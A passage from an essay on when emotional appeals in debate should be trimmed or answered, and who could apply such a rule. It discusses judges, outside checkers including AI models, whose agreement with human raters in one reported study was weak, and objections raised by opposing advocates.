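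The standard works less well for large numbers. A visitor to Rokia's village could see one hungry girl but not 11 million hungry people. If the strength of an appeal had to match what an eyewitness would feel, a famine would seem hardly worse than one family's poverty. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports a study of how 9,187 people chose between medical aid projects. Some features were much easier to evaluate on their own than others, and the easiest was the proportion of people a project would rescue. An advocate for the larger group may therefore need to describe one person's hunger and then say how many others share it.

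The right to answer in kind could also do harm if read too strictly. The advocates who want staff to tell Margaret the truth can talk about trust and respect, but they may have nothing as moving as her tears. A rule that required both sides to have equally moving material would then exclude her tears, even if her suffering really is worse. The condition should instead guarantee both sides the same freedom to use emotion, enough notice to prepare and time to reply. Even then, a judge who is already in tears may not be able to take in the reply, and equal time may not solve that problem.

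The rule should trim an appeal that is true but exaggerated, because excluding the whole passage would discard good evidence. If an advocate says that Margaret's mornings are worse than torture, the checker can strike out the comparison and keep the description of her mornings. Removing the comparison loses little evidence by the likelihood-ratio test, because the advocate could exaggerate just as easily if the claim were false.

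### Who could apply it

The judge who decides the debate is a poor choice to apply the rule, because a passage has already moved him by the time he asks whether it is too moving. Wistrich and colleagues found that sympathy affected professional judges even on technical questions. Someone else could review the speeches before the debate's judge sees them, as a second court could review photographs.

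An AI model could do this cheaply, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Chen and Eger asked two models to predict their human raters' scores. The correlation with the overall human scores was 0.31 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.35 for DeepSeek-V3.2, where 1 means perfect agreement on the ranking and 0 means none. Both models did best at judging logical support. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was only 0.14 for acceptability, though the narrower rule doesn't require judging that. The experiment covered only two models, which had instructions but no special training, and stronger models may do better.

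The human raters also agreed only weakly with one another. Even among the three whom the researchers kept because they agreed best, correlations between individual raters ranged from about 0.29 to 0.39. The models' scores may therefore reflect how unclear the task is as much as any weakness in the models.

Averaging people's ratings would make human decisions more consistent. If single raters correlate at 0.3, then by a standard formula the average ratings of two separate panels of nine would correlate at about 0.8. But nine people from the same background may share the same mistake, as most panels in Charleston would have about Douglass. In that case, a larger panel would only make them more confident in it.

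The opposing advocate has a better motive to look for faults. Macagno and Walton (2010), whom Chen and Eger cite, hold that emotive language can be reasonable as long as others remain free to question it. An opponent could object that a fact is false, that it is irrelevant to the dispute, or that the appeal goes beyond the fact. The opponent would have to point to the words at fault, roughly as Diodotus did when he answered Cleon. The judge would hear both the appeal and the objection, and so would have more information than after a private edit. Opponents might object to every moving sentence, so each side would need a limit on its objections or a penalty for those that fail.

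Dividing the work between a checker and the advocate's opponents would suit the different conditions. Before the judge reads that Margaret cries until lunch, a checker, human or AI, can look up whether it is true. The opponents can then argue about whether her tears justify a lie. Some selective appeals will still survive, because an advocate can describe true and relevant facts fairly while leaving out that Margaret is cheerful in the afternoons and asks for nobody. A checker who works only from the advocate's speech would not catch that omission, but an opponent who has visited the care home could.
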